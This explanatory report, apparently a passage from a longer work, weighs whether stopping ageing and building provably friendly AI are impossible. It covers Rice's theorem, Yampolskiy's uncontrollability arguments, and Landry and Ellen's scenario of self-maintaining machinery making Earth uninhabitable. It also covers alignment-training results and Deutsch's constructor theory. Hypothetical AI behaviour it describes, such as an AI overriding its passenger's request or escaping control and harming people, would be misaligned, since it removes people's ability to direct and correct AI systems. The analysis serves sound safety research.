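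Oxford University Press's *Stem Cells* describes how the jellyfish *Turritopsis dohrnii*, which biologists often call immortal, can return from its adult form to something like an embryonic state. Hoffmann objects that the adult has to disappear in the process. So the jellyfish is evidence that old cells can make young ones, but a person who did the same would lose everything they had learned.

The germ line, the chain of cells linking parents to children through eggs and sperm, is the strongest evidence against Myers's second step. It has continued unbroken for more than three billion years, and biologists have argued since the nineteenth century about why. *Cellular senescence, rejuvenation and potential immortality* contrasts August Weismann, who thought germ cells potentially immortal, with Émile Maupas, who thought that all cells age and that sex rejuvenates them. On either view, living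 matter can be copied again and again without wearing out.

Myers acknowledges this and attributes it to the resets in his fourth step. Nelson and Masel give a fuller explanation. Every generation passes through a single cell, so selection can remove cells that work badly at that stage and bodies whose cells later work together badly. The method depends on discarding most of the candidates, so it is no use to an individual who wants to survive. It could be useful for growing replacement tissue, where most of the cells can be discarded.

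### How long people live now

Jeanne Calment of France died in 1997 at 122, and no one is known to have reached 120 since. In 2016 Xiao Dong, Brandon Milholland and Jan Vijg argued that the record age at death had stopped rising in the 1990s, and put the natural limit at about 115 years. Two years later Elisabetta Barbi and colleagues analysed records of nearly 4,000 Italians aged 105 or over and found that their risk of death levelled off at about 50% a year.

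As More's remark suggests, a yearly risk of death that levels off at 50% has much the same effect as a fixed limit on lifespan. At that rate, about one in 4,000 people who reach 110 would reach 122, and about one in a million would reach 130. Demographers who disagree about whether a fixed limit exists can therefore still agree that nobody alive today should expect to reach 150 without a new kind of treatment.

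Physicists who study ageing have reached a similar range by modelling how well a body recovers from disturbances, such as swings in blood pressure. In their models, that ability fails somewhere between the ages of 120 and 150, as Max Unfried of the National University of Singapore explains in Nautilus' *Could Physics Help Us Solve the Mystery of Aging?* (2026). He estimates that treating the disturbances could add up to 15 healthy years, while a longer maximum lifespan would require restoring the ability to recover. He describes the limit as one for humans with their "existing blueprints". Fight Aging!'s *Back to Debating Limits to Human Life Span Again* (2022), written by an advocate of treatment, likewise accepts a limit near 120 for people whose damage goes unrepaired. None of these data come from people who have had the kind of repair that advocates want.

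### The first human trials

The most ambitious treatment to reach patients so far is partial reprogramming. Shinya Yamanaka discovered that four proteins can turn an adult cell back into something like an embryonic stem cell. Full reprogramming would be dangerous in a living animal, because cells lose their specialised functions and can become cancerous. Partial reprogramming stops early, in the hope that the cell becomes younger but keeps its specialised function. In an early experiment, mice with progeria, a disease that resembles very fast ageing, lived 30% longer on average, as Max (2026) recounts in *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* But a treatment for progeria might not work on ordinary ageing.

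In April 2026 a doctor in California gave the first patient ER-100, a gene therapy that uses three of Yamanaka's four proteins. The patient, a man in his early seventies, has glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. A virus carries the genes into nerve cells in the eye, and the genes switch on only while the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline (Ledford 2026, *World-first*). The trial is due to enrol about 18 people aged 40 to 85 at four sites. Each receives one dose and eight weeks of doxycycline (FindATrial, *ER-100 treatment for open-angle glaucoma and non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy*). The trial mainly tests safety, and doctors will follow the participants for up to five years.

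In October the company behind the trial, Life Biosciences, reported that the first three participants had tolerated the lowest dose well and that there were early signs of an effect on their field of vision (The Biotech Times, *Life Biosciences reports Phase 1 ER-100 data in glaucoma*, 2026). Three people are far too few to show that the treatment helps, and even a complete success would apply to only one tissue in the eye.

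The trial is relevant to the theoretical argument. Researchers' main worry about reprogramming is cancer, which Nelson and Masel's model would predict for a treatment that makes cells more vigorous. Reprogramming changes the chemical marks that switch genes on and off but not the DNA sequence, so it does not correct the copying errors Myers had in mind.

It is also hard to tell whether a drug has slowed ageing or only treated a disease. *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test* (Garth, 2026) describes a trial of the drug rentosertib in patients with a disease that scars the lungs. Six "ageing clocks", which estimate biological age from proteins, gave younger readings in the trial. But the disease may alter the same proteins, so the younger readings could reflect improvement in the disease. In 2002 three prominent researchers wrote that "no purported anti-aging intervention has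 been proved to modify aging", and this is still true for humans.

Another company, NewLimit, plans to test a reprogramming treatment for the liver in 2027. Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte, who led the progeria experiment, told Max that reversing any of the main features of ageing might take 30 years, and that he did not expect to live to see it.

### Which obstacles are physical

Hoffmann's physical premise is that molecules at body temperature will always suffer some damage, so a body will always need maintenance, and no maintenance is perfect. This is a strong reason to think that medicine cannot make anyone live forever, but it does not imply that there is a maximum age or that the risk of death must rise with age.

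Nelson and Masel's double bind is biological. As Wagner notes, it does not depend on the details of any one species, but it does depend on a body having to replace its cells from its own stock. The 120-to-150-year range is also biological, since it describes people as they are now.

No known method overcomes the remaining obstacles. Nobody can correct scattered DNA errors in trillions of cells, rejuvenate a whole person without a serious risk of cancer, or restore an old brain and keep its memories. Myers complained that no transhumanist he had read had adequately addressed accumulating errors. That was a fair criticism of their plans, but he presented the problem as a consequence of thermodynamics. Unfried is more careful, saying only that it is "currently not possible" to target the random damage that heat does to molecules.

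## Impossibility arguments against friendly AI

People who argue that nobody can build a friendly AI cite theorems about computation, natural selection among machines, and the lack of any proof that it can be done. The theorems are the most rigorous of these arguments. Like the no-go theorems of physics, they rule out a particular goal under particular assumptions, so it matters whether that goal is friendly AI.

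### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a program that could do this, a tester, existed. It could be used to write a program D that takes the text of any program p and checks whether p stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if p would stop, and stops if p would run forever. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, which is a contradiction, so the tester cannot exist.

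In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this to almost everything that programs do. A program's behaviour is the output it gives for each input, though on some inputs it may run for ever and give none. A property of this behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program has it. The theorem does not cover facts about a program's text, such as how many lines it has.

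Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies the theorem to AGI, meaning AI that can handle any kind of intellectual task. Safety depends on what a system does, and some programs are safe while others are not, so no algorithm can sort all programs correctly into safe and unsafe. The proof turns a safety checker into Turing's impossible tester:

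1. Suppose a checker could decide for every program whether it is safe. Count a program that runs for ever without output as safe, and let B be any unsafe program.
2. To find out whether some program M stops on input w, write a new program Q. Whatever its own input, Q first runs M on w. If M finishes, Q then does whatever B does.
3. If M never stops, Q never produces any output, so Q is safe. If M stops, Q behaves like B, so Q is unsafe.
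4. The checker's result for Q therefore shows whether M stops. Since no program can find that out in every case, the checker cannot exist.

Anyone who counts endless silence as unsafe can run the same proof with a safe program in place of B.

### Proving one program safe

A builder does not need a method that works for every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, draws an analogy with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

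A heating controller with one rule switches the heater on if the room is below 18 °C and otherwise switches it off. If "unsafe" means ever sending the command "open the gas valve", this controller is safe, because it has only two possible outputs and neither is that command.

Other programs are much harder to judge. One might search all positive whole numbers a, b and c and all powers n above 2 for a case where aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, and open the gas valve if it finds one. For more than three centuries, nobody could have said whether this program was safe. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, published in 1995, shows that no such case exists, so the program will never open the valve.

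Gumbau Mezquita's theorem rules out a method that certifies safety "infallibly, completely, and tractably", meaning without errors, without missing any safe system and within a reasonable time. Developers have a much easier task because they need only one design that they can show is safe, so they can give up completeness and discard every design that resists proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment.

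In 2009 a research team in Australia published a proof that seL4, the core of an operating system that people use, does what its specification requires. The program has about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof, which a computer checked, has about 200,000. The team could not have tested every case, since a single kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. Instead, they reasoned about all the states together, the way one proves something about all triangles at once.

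The proof assumed that the processor works as its makers describe. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in common processors that let one program read another's secrets, and a proof about code alone could not have revealed them. A friendly AI would raise two further problems. Today's leading AI systems consist largely of billions of learned numbers, which nobody knows how to analyse as the seL4 team analysed its code. The team also had an exact specification to work from, and nobody has written one for "reliably acts for people's good". Nobody yet knows how to solve either problem, but Rice's theorem does not show that they are unsolvable.

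### What the other theorems exclude

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, collected several dozen such results and sorted them into five categories by how they work:

- Deduction covers limits on certainty, including the theorems of Turing, Rice and Gödel.
- Induction covers limits on learning from experience, because any finite amount of experience fits many different theories.
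- Indistinguishability covers cases where different hidden causes produce exactly the same data, so that even unlimited data cannot separate them.
- Trade-offs cover goals that people cannot fully achieve together.
- Intractability covers problems that would take too much time or memory.

One indistinguishability result that bears directly on friendly AI is about inferring what people want from what they do. Someone who loses a game of chess may have tried to win and played badly, or tried to lose and played well. The moves are the same either way, so an AI that learned only from behaviour could not tell which. People make this judgement all the time by assuming that most players want to win. The theorem shows that an AI needs some such assumption, but not whether its designers can supply a good one.

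Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting describes a trade-off between fairness conditions. Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet every condition on a short list. Majority voting, for example, can fail to produce a ranking at all. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The theorem is a problem for an AI that must rank every possible future on behalf of humanity, but much less of one for an AI that only has to avoid futures that nearly everyone ranks last.

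Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some of the theorems are too specific, or rest on hidden assumptions that limit their use. For example, the "no free lunch" theorems show that all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight, but the real world is far more regular than that average, and learning methods do work in it. The "good regulator" theorem is about the best possible controllers, and Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that a controller can be good enough without being the best. According to *impossibility theorems in ai*, Brcic's short account of the subject, some other proofs depend on defining a superintelligence as strictly more intelligent than humans, and derive the limit from that gap.

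Their table also includes the "Uncontrollability of AI" theorem from an earlier paper by Yampolskiy, and marks it as proved only "under degenerate conditions". Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, considers an AI that takes every order literally and receives the order "Disobey!" Obeying that order would mean disobeying it, and vice versa, so the AI's owner does not fully control it. The logic is sound, but it applies equally to a human servant, and an owner who never gives that order loses no control because of it.

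Control and friendliness are also different goals. Yampolskiy illustrates this with a self-driving car whose passenger asks it to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where that is safe. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to one. Under delegated control, it does not wait for orders, and may take the passenger to the gym because exercise would be good for them. A friendly AI in Yudkowsky's sense could be of this last type. People who want to stay in charge have reason to reject such an AI, but a proof that they could not control it would leave open whether it could act for their good.

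Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that the results on deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security. This excludes friendly AI as an absolute goal, but a failure risk of one in a million could still be achievable.

### AI that rewrites itself

A proof about a program may no longer hold once the program changes. Gumbau Mezquita therefore treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and asks whether an algorithm could always tell in advance if a safe program will still be safe after its next change. Staying safe through a change is itself a non-trivial property, so he applies Rice's theorem again and concludes that no algorithm could. He argues that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting safety certificate, and he no longer counts such a system as general. A second AI as supervisor would not help, he argues, because any AI able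 to audit a general AI would itself be general and need its own supervisor.

The architect's reply also applies here. Suppose the heating controller learns, and every night rewrites the code that predicts when people will come home. Its behaviour keeps changing, but a fixed last line restricts its commands to "on" and "off". The proof that it never opens the gas valve still holds as long as that line doesn't change.

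Gumbau Mezquita could answer that a truly general AI is able to rewrite any line, including the last, but being able to change a line does not give the AI a reason to change it. Yudkowsky argued in 2006 that he would not knowingly take a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. A program could likewise be free to rewrite everything and still adopt only the changes it has proved safe. This does not conflict with Rice's theorem, because checking a finished proof is mechanical and always ends. Such a program would miss some safe improvements because it could not prove them safe.

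Proofs are also attractive for a system that changes often. Suppose each rewrite carries an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the AI's goals. The chance of surviving a billion rewrites is then about one in 10⁴³⁴. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* explains that proofs avoid this build-up because, if their axioms are true, they add no significant independent risk at each step. *What I Think, If Not Why* describes a friendly AI whose guarantee lasts through a billion changes. The guarantee would cover the AI's rule for choosing actions, but not the effects of those actions in the world.

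Löb's theorem, which Brcic and Yampolskiy list under deduction, makes this harder. Informally, it says that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that everything it proves is true. An AI handing over to a successor with the same axioms therefore cannot prove that the successor's proofs are trustworthy. It could choose a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. *Tiling Agents* reports partial solutions to some simple versions of the problem and none to others, and states that its setting is very far from a realistic AI.

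Even a perfect proof would depend on the hardware working correctly. *Technical definitions of FAI*, a 2005 message on the mailing list SL4, assigns a probability to faulty transistors and requires that one wrong bit not destroy the system. So not all early advocates of provable friendliness had zero risk in mind.

Another way to avoid Rice's theorem is to build only AI that is certain to stop. As Gumbau Mezquita reports, Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that if a machine is finite and always stops, people can in principle check everything it will ever do. Gumbau Mezquita replies with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no procedure can list all the statements in a standard logical language that are true of every finite structure. People could then check a particular finite machine but would have no general method for guaranteeing something about all the finite machines it might turn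 into.

This reply requires a machine that can grow without limit. If its size is limited, as it would be on Earth, it can turn into only finitely many other machines, and the theorem no longer applies. Checking them all could still take longer than the universe has existed, and Gumbau Mezquita is right that this matters. That would make exhaustive checking impossible in practice, but the seL4 team's proof did not need it.

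### Natural selection among machines

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist and philosopher of design, and Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from Landry, start from evolution instead of computation. They are concerned with machinery that no longer needs people. It runs its own mines, chip factories and power stations, and it keeps learning. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Parts wear out, so the machinery must keep producing new ones, and its code changes as it learns. The parts and code in use therefore vary over time.
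2. Some variants affect their surroundings in ways that help them last longer or spread further. These become more common even if nothing in the machinery plans it.
3. A control system has to sense what is happening, predict the effects, compare them with a target and correct them. It can do this for only a tiny share of the machinery's physical effects, so it cannot stop the selection in step 2.
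4. Making and running machines favours conditions that are deadly to people, such as extreme temperatures, toxic chemicals and very little water or oxygen.
5. Over time, therefore, the machinery changes the Earth until nobody can live on it.

Ellen calls this "substrate-needs convergence", where the substrate is the material something is made of. Landry estimates it would take less than 500 years. The argument resembles Nelson and Masel's account of ageing, in which selection favours cells that stop working for the rest of the body. Both arguments leave out repair from outside, here because people no longer build or maintain the machines.

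Ellen makes two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that nobody can ever give a sound statistical guarantee that the long-term risk of extinction will stay below some acceptable percentage. The second is that this risk rises towards certainty. The first claim is weaker, but it would be enough to defeat a bounded goal, which depends on such a percentage.

In a long online exchange with Ellen, one critic accepted that the pressure from machines' physical needs is real but denied that it must prevail. AI did not evolve to care about people, but alignment researchers are trying to design that care into it. Societies can also resist a temptation for many generations, as Hindus in India have done by not eating cows. Engineers could add many independent safeguards, so that control would be lost only if all of them failed at once. The critic thought it easy to describe simple worlds in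 which a control system succeeds, so success depends on the particular minds and the particular world. In this view, Ellen's arguments supported at best "practical unsolvability", not unsolvability in principle.

Ellen answered that practical unsolvability would be enough to justify restricting AI. Ellen also replied that the cows need almost the same surroundings as people do, and that a few thousand years is a short time in evolution. Almost all machines would also have to show restraint, since a small group without it could be enough to kill everyone. Redundant safeguards work in aircraft because engineers know what they are protecting and conditions stay fairly stable, whereas learning machinery keeps changing in ways its designers did not foresee. Ellen's underlying argument is that selection acts on all of the machinery's physical effects, while control acts only on the few that it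 can track.

Another reader thought that Ellen had asserted this inequality more than proved it, and that seems right. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable without tracking air molecules because it only needs to control temperature. Ellen answers that people depend on innumerable conditions besides temperature and pressure. That may be so, but the dispute is then about amounts. Ellen frames the question as whether the possible control is at least as great as the control needed, and nobody has calculated either.

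Step 2 is also weaker than it looks, because selection needs variation and digital copying can be extremely exact. With a standard 256-bit checksum, the chance that a random error goes undetected is about one in 10⁷⁷. If the code that holds an AI's goals changes only when the AI intends it to, selection has very little variation to act on there. Ellen can reply that learning constantly produces new code elsewhere, and that selection among those pieces could change what the whole system does. The argument gives reason to worry about machines that maintain themselves without people, but it doesn't prove physical impossibility, because steps 3 and 4 are claims about engineering and chemistry that could be false without any law of nature being wrong.

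### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy's best-known argument does not rely on any theorem. He writes that standard practice in computer science is to show that a problem can be solved before investing in it. A whole field was working on controlling AI, but he knew of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that the problem could be solved.

Computer scientists follow this practice less strictly than he suggests. The simplex method, which companies use to plan production and deliveries, dates from 1947, and nobody would have gained by waiting for Leonid Khachiyan's 1979 proof that an efficient algorithm exists for the problems it solves.

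The missing proof also matters less than it might seem to. Yampolskiy writes that nobody knows the status of the control problem "with any degree of confidence". But he concludes in the same paper that the problem "is not solvable" and that people can at best hope for safer AI, never 100% safe AI. The published journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, repeats this conclusion. The two claims are consistent only if "not solvable" refers to perfect safety. He adds that anything less than 100% is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. That is a judgement about acceptable risk, and it is hard to live by because an asteroid or a supervolcano could kill everyone even if nobody built an AI.

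Yampolskiy also quotes Yudkowsky's argument that the burden of proof lies with those who call friendly AI impossible, because their claim covers every possible design for a mind and a single counterexample would refute it. Yudkowsky mentions that some people are nice and wish they were nicer. They show that a mind can care about people, but they are weaker evidence about friendly AI, because no human has been vastly more capable than everyone else or able to rewrite their own brain. One reader of Ellen's post doubted that people who could rewrite themselves would stay as they are, and thought they might just make themselves feel good.

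Neither side is proved right by the other's failure to prove its case. A company that wants to build a superhuman AI owes the public evidence that it is safe enough, as the maker of a new drug does. If the company has no such evidence, that is a reason to stop it, but it doesn't show that the evidence can never exist.

### Looking for a second law of safety

*Designing for perpetual control* opens with a remark by Yampolskiy that people who want lasting AI safety are trying to solve "a perpetual motion problem". Physicists reject perpetual motion machines without examining their designs because a physical law rules out every such machine. For the comparison to work as an argument, someone would have to name a law that rules out every design for lasting AI safety.

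The second law of thermodynamics allows an AI to preserve its goals, even though heat and radiation damage the hardware that stores them. A computer is not a closed system, so it can correct errors and pass the entropy to its surroundings. By Landauer's principle, the minimum energy needed to reset every bit of a petabyte (a million gigabytes) at room temperature is about 0.00002 joules. Real computers use far more than this, but their power supplies can provide it.

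Rice's theorem also fails to rule out friendly AI the way the second law of thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion. It limits people's ability to check programs, but safe programs can still exist. Yampolskiy himself says that a fixed program for playing tic-tac-toe is fully controllable and safe. Perpetual motion has no comparable easy case, because the second law forbids it in a toy machine as much as in a power station.

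The cyberneticist Ross Ashby's "law of requisite variety" comes closer. Suppose a controller has 10 possible responses and faces 1,000 possible disturbances, and that under any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. The controller then cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below 1,000/10, or 100. The law is a theorem, and it captures much of what Ellen means by the limits of control. But all 100 outcomes may be harmless. The assumption about disturbances also often fails. For example, a thick wall can keep the air in a room equally still in a thousand different winds. To get from Ashby's law to human extinction, someone would have to show that a lethal outcome always remains possible, for every controller and every environment.

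If the risk at each step never falls below some fixed minimum, repeated risk rules out permanent safety, just as it rules out eternal life. *Designing for perpetual control* concedes that no learning machine can outlast the universe's supply of usable energy, and argues that the longer people want the safety to last, the more their problem resembles perpetual motion. The resemblance is weaker over a limited time. If an AI changes itself 1,000 times in a century, keeping the total risk of failure below one in a million requires a risk of about one in a billion for each change. Nobody knows how to achieve that for an AI, but no known law of physics forbids it.

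### What Yudkowsky has said an impossibility proof would need

In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that a proof against friendly AI would have to establish one of two things. The first is that people cannot know, with a low limit on the total chance of failure, that an AI's way of making decisions will stay stable as it copies or modifies itself many times. The second is that people cannot tie those decisions, with the same low limit, to the consequences the programmers intended, as the AI represents them in its changing picture of the world.

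Either proof would have to show that a bounded goal is unachievable. It would not be enough to show that the risk can never be exactly zero or that no method can check every program. Gumbau Mezquita comes closest to proving the version about self-modification, but his theorem is about arbitrary systems, whereas Yudkowsky's test requires a proof that no design can succeed.

Ellen quotes this passage and can fairly object that Yudkowsky addresses only consequences as the AI represents them. Ellen worries about effects that the AI never represents. An AI could keep the goals its makers gave it and still poison the air through a process it had failed to notice. A full proof that friendly AI is possible would also have to address that danger, which the guarantee in *What I Think, If Not Why* is not meant to cover.

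By 2022 Yudkowsky expected people to fail at building friendly AI. That year he published a long list of reasons why AI was likely to kill everyone, including that researchers may get only one try with an AI powerful enough to do so. But he did not claim that any of these problems would be impossible for human science to solve with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a century in the future. He also said he would accept a useful, powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

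Ellen compares the 2022 list with Yudkowsky's 2008 remark that an impossible problem may seem less impossible after a few years of study, and suggests that the study has mostly uncovered more problems. Yudkowsky has become more pessimistic about what people can do in the time they have. He fears that friendly AI is practically impossible, but he has not claimed that it is physically impossible. The distinction matters to anyone deciding whether to slow AI development, because more time would help with the obstacles he describes. If Ellen is right, more time would not help, and the only remedy is never to build such machines.

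### Partial progress

Researchers cannot yet test friendliness in an AI that far exceeds human abilities, but they can test whether training makes existing models behave better in new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour to about zero on a separate test that placed the model itself in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic sets out how the model should act and why.

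Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but did not improve results in separate audits. A model can therefore do well on the test without behaving better in general. The advice training is more encouraging because the model had to apply what it had learned from advising others to its own actions.

Jack Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some kinds of training carry over and others don't. Together, the two accounts suggest that researchers can influence how a model behaves in new situations but cannot yet do it reliably.

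A score of about zero also doesn't show that the risk of failure is as low as one in a million. If a model passes n independent test cases without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such cases is below about 3/n. To support a rate of one in a million, it would have to pass about three million cases without a failure. The cases would also have to be a fair sample of the situations the AI will meet in use, and nobody knows how to draw such a sample for an AI that can do things no earlier system could.

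## When no law forbids a goal and no method is known

No known law of physics forbids stopping ageing or building a friendly AI that meets a stated limit on risk, but nobody knows how to do either. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), David Deutsch argues that only a lack of knowledge prevents us from achieving such goals.

### Deutsch's claim

Deutsch divides all conceivable changes to physical objects into three kinds. Some never happen because a law of nature forbids them, such as sending a message faster than light. Some happen by themselves, as when hydrogen collapses into stars. Others happen only where the right knowledge is present, in genes or in brains. A seed's genes contain the instructions for turning air and water into a tree, and engineers know how to turn raw materials into a radio telescope. In a passage that in/congruent's *Travelling at the speed of light* (2023) reproduces,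 he concludes that any transformation "to be performed in a given time with given resources" is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge.

His argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that no law forbids some transformation, yet technology could never achieve it, whatever anyone knew.
2. That would be a regularity in nature, and people could test it by trying to bring the transformation about.
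3. Every regularity in nature has an explanation.
4. The explanation would be a law of nature or follow from one, so a law would forbid the transformation after all.

Something may never happen even though no law of nature forbids it. Nobody has made a solid gold ball a mile wide, and probably nobody will, but only because gold is scarce and the ball would be useless. Philosophers contrast it with a ball of enriched uranium of the same size, which would explode long before anyone finished it. More knowledge would not make the uranium ball possible, and physicists can name the laws that forbid it.

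Step 3 is the easiest to doubt. In a review, the physicist Howard Barnum (2012) calls Deutsch's conclusions "often sweeping", and this premise is sweeping too. Physicists might one day reach a regularity that nothing deeper explains. The argument can survive that, because if a ban held no matter what anyone knew, physicists would presumably call it a law even without an explanation. But then the claim nearly follows from what people mean by "law".

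Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* raises a similar worry, that "We can solve a problem if we know how" looks like a tautology. The essay answers that Deutsch is claiming there are no barriers apart from the laws of physics. That claim could be false, so it is not a tautology. Chimpanzees will never build a radio telescope, although no law forbids one, because they cannot create the necessary knowledge. Deutsch thinks that people have no such limit and can turn anything into anything else that the laws allow.

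### Physics as a list of tasks

Deutsch has also tried to rebuild physics around this division. Physicists usually start from an initial state and laws of motion, and calculate what happens next. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), he proposed stating the laws in terms of which transformations can be caused, which cannot, and why. *Constructor Theory of Information* (2014) makes this the theory's basic principle and conjectures that all other laws of physics fit it.

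In this theory, a task is a list of permitted inputs, each paired with one or more permitted outputs. A constructor is anything that can perform a task and keep the ability to perform it again. A car factory is roughly a constructor, and so is a catalyst, which speeds up a chemical reaction without any net change to itself. A task is possible if the laws of nature impose "no limit, short of perfection" on how accurately something could perform it, or on how well that thing could keep its ability to do so. Otherwise it is impossible.

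The description of a task must include its energy sources and waste products, so a wheel with a hidden battery doesn't count as a perpetual motion machine. Deutsch shows this by working backwards. If the battery dies on run 100, the machine can't do the task again afterwards, so it wasn't a constructor after run 99, nor after run 98, and so on back to the beginning.

The same way of thinking fills a gap in the usual argument against perpetual motion. Energy conservation alone would allow a device to supply energy for ever while its own energy became more and more negative, so physicists also have to assume that every system has a lowest possible energy. Deutsch's version needs only the statement that a task is impossible if it would change the total energy of the things a constructor acts on.

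The words "short of perfection" matter for absolute goals because Deutsch presumes that no perfect constructor exists. He counts a task as possible if people could in principle make the error as small as they like, though perhaps never zero. By that standard, a friendly AI with a failure risk below one in a million, or one in a billion, might be possible. The definition does not cover an AI with no risk at all.

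"No law forbids it" can also be a weaker claim than "it is possible" as used here. The laws of motion permit rare chance falls in entropy, but that doesn't make it possible to build a machine that produces them on demand. *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* treats this difference between a permitted process and a possible task as central to the second law.

Constructor theory is still a research programme, as Deutsch and Marletto (2025) describe it in *Constructor theory of time*. Its fundamental laws do not mention time, so Deutsch and Marletto have had to work out how such laws can give meaning to duration. *Tests of constructor theory* (2026) considers whether results from quantum information theory might carry over into whatever theory replaces quantum mechanics. Success there would be an achievement, but it wouldn't confirm the claim in Deutsch's book. Every task is either possible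 or impossible by definition, but that doesn't settle whether people can learn to perform all the possible ones.

### Guessing a 256-bit key

Much of Deutsch's claim depends on the phrase "in a given time with given resources". Suppose someone encrypts a file with a key of 256 random bits. There are 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷, possible keys. A machine that tries 10¹⁸ keys a second would need about 10⁵⁹ seconds to try them all. If it had been running since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago, its chance of having found the key would be about four in 10⁴².

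No law of nature is specifically about this key, and any single guess could be right. But the laws make failure virtually certain with this machine and a deadline of one century, so the search may count as forbidden on Deutsch's wording. In this report's terms, it is only practically impossible. His claim stays true because it groups practical impossibility with physical impossibility. That is a serious loss of information for someone choosing what to work on, since asking for more time makes sense only when the impossibility is practical.

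Without a deadline, it is less clear whether physics forbids the search. If the machine erased just one bit per guess at room temperature, Landauer's limit implies that it would use at least 3 × 10⁵⁶ joules, the energy in the mass of nearly two billion Suns. A reversible computer could in principle avoid most of that energy use, but it would still have to run for more than 10⁵¹ years, by which time the protons in its parts may have decayed. Whether anyone could finish the search then depends on the cosmology that Dyson and his critics argued about.

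A better method would also shorten the search. In 1996 Lov Grover discovered that a quantum computer could search N keys in roughly √N steps. At 10¹⁸ steps a second, the search would take about 3 × 10²⁰ seconds, which is still more than 600 times the age of the universe but shorter than before by a factor of more than 10³⁸. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use lack some weakness that would make guessing unnecessary, and someone who finds a written copy of the key doesn't need to search at all. The figure of 10⁵⁹ seconds applies only to trying the keys one by one.

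The phrase "given the right knowledge" is also odd in the burglar's case, because the right knowledge for opening the file is the 256-bit key. Anyone who has the key can open the file immediately, so opening it is achievable given the right knowledge, but that doesn't help someone who doesn't have the key.

### Whether anyone can find the knowledge

*What are your impossible problems?* includes a contributor who lost memories after drowning and may be in the same position. No law forbids a brain that contains those memories, since one existed before the accident. If traces survive in the damaged tissue, doctors might one day learn to read them and restore the memories. If no trace survives anywhere people can reach, the missing knowledge is the memories themselves, which general brain research will not supply. Deutsch could consistently say that the laws forbid recovering the memories from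 what is left in this second case, but nobody can yet tell which case it is.

Turing's theorem raises a harder problem, because it shows that no single method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program stops or runs for ever. There may therefore be programs for which nobody will ever know the answer. Yet one of the two answers is always correct, and giving it is a trivial task for anyone who knows which it is. Deutsch could reply that a correct answer given by luck isn't knowledge, because he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in taking knowledge to consist of explanations. He would then have to show that people can find an explanation for every answer they need, but his argument assumes only that explanations of regularities exist.

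Deutsch doesn't promise that people will succeed. *The Principle of Optimism*, which reproduces his text, uses an old story about a condemned prisoner who wins a reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk. The prisoner might persuade the king to repeal the law, learn a conjuring trick that makes the horse seem to talk, or escape. Deutsch calls the list of possibilities infinite and points out that only one has to work. A prisoner who needs a new idea to survive can't know it today, so it would be a mistake to plan as though it will never come.

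This is good advice for a prisoner with nothing to lose, but an infinite list doesn't guarantee good odds. If the first item has a 1/100 chance of working and each later item has half the chance of the one before it, the chance that any of them works is below 2%. The prisoner also has a deadline, and the "given time" in Deutsch's claim covers only performing the transformation, not discovering how to do it. A treatment for ageing might take an hour to give and three centuries to discover.

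### Telling which side a goal is on

Deutsch's example of an achievable goal is a simple fusion reactor. It was beyond the technology of 2011, but he wrote that physicists were confident no law forbids it. Their confidence was independent of his argument. They knew that fusion powers the Sun and hydrogen bombs, and they could calculate the conditions a reactor would need.

Someone who cannot point to an example in nature could try to show that a goal is possible by breaking it into steps. Deutsch conjectures a law that a chain of possible tasks is itself possible if each step's output is a suitable input for the next. An advocate of stopping ageing could use this law by showing that doctors could in principle repair every kind of damage without undoing the other repairs. That condition is hard to meet. For example, a treatment that rejuvenates cells but makes some cancerous does not leave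 the body fit for the next repair.

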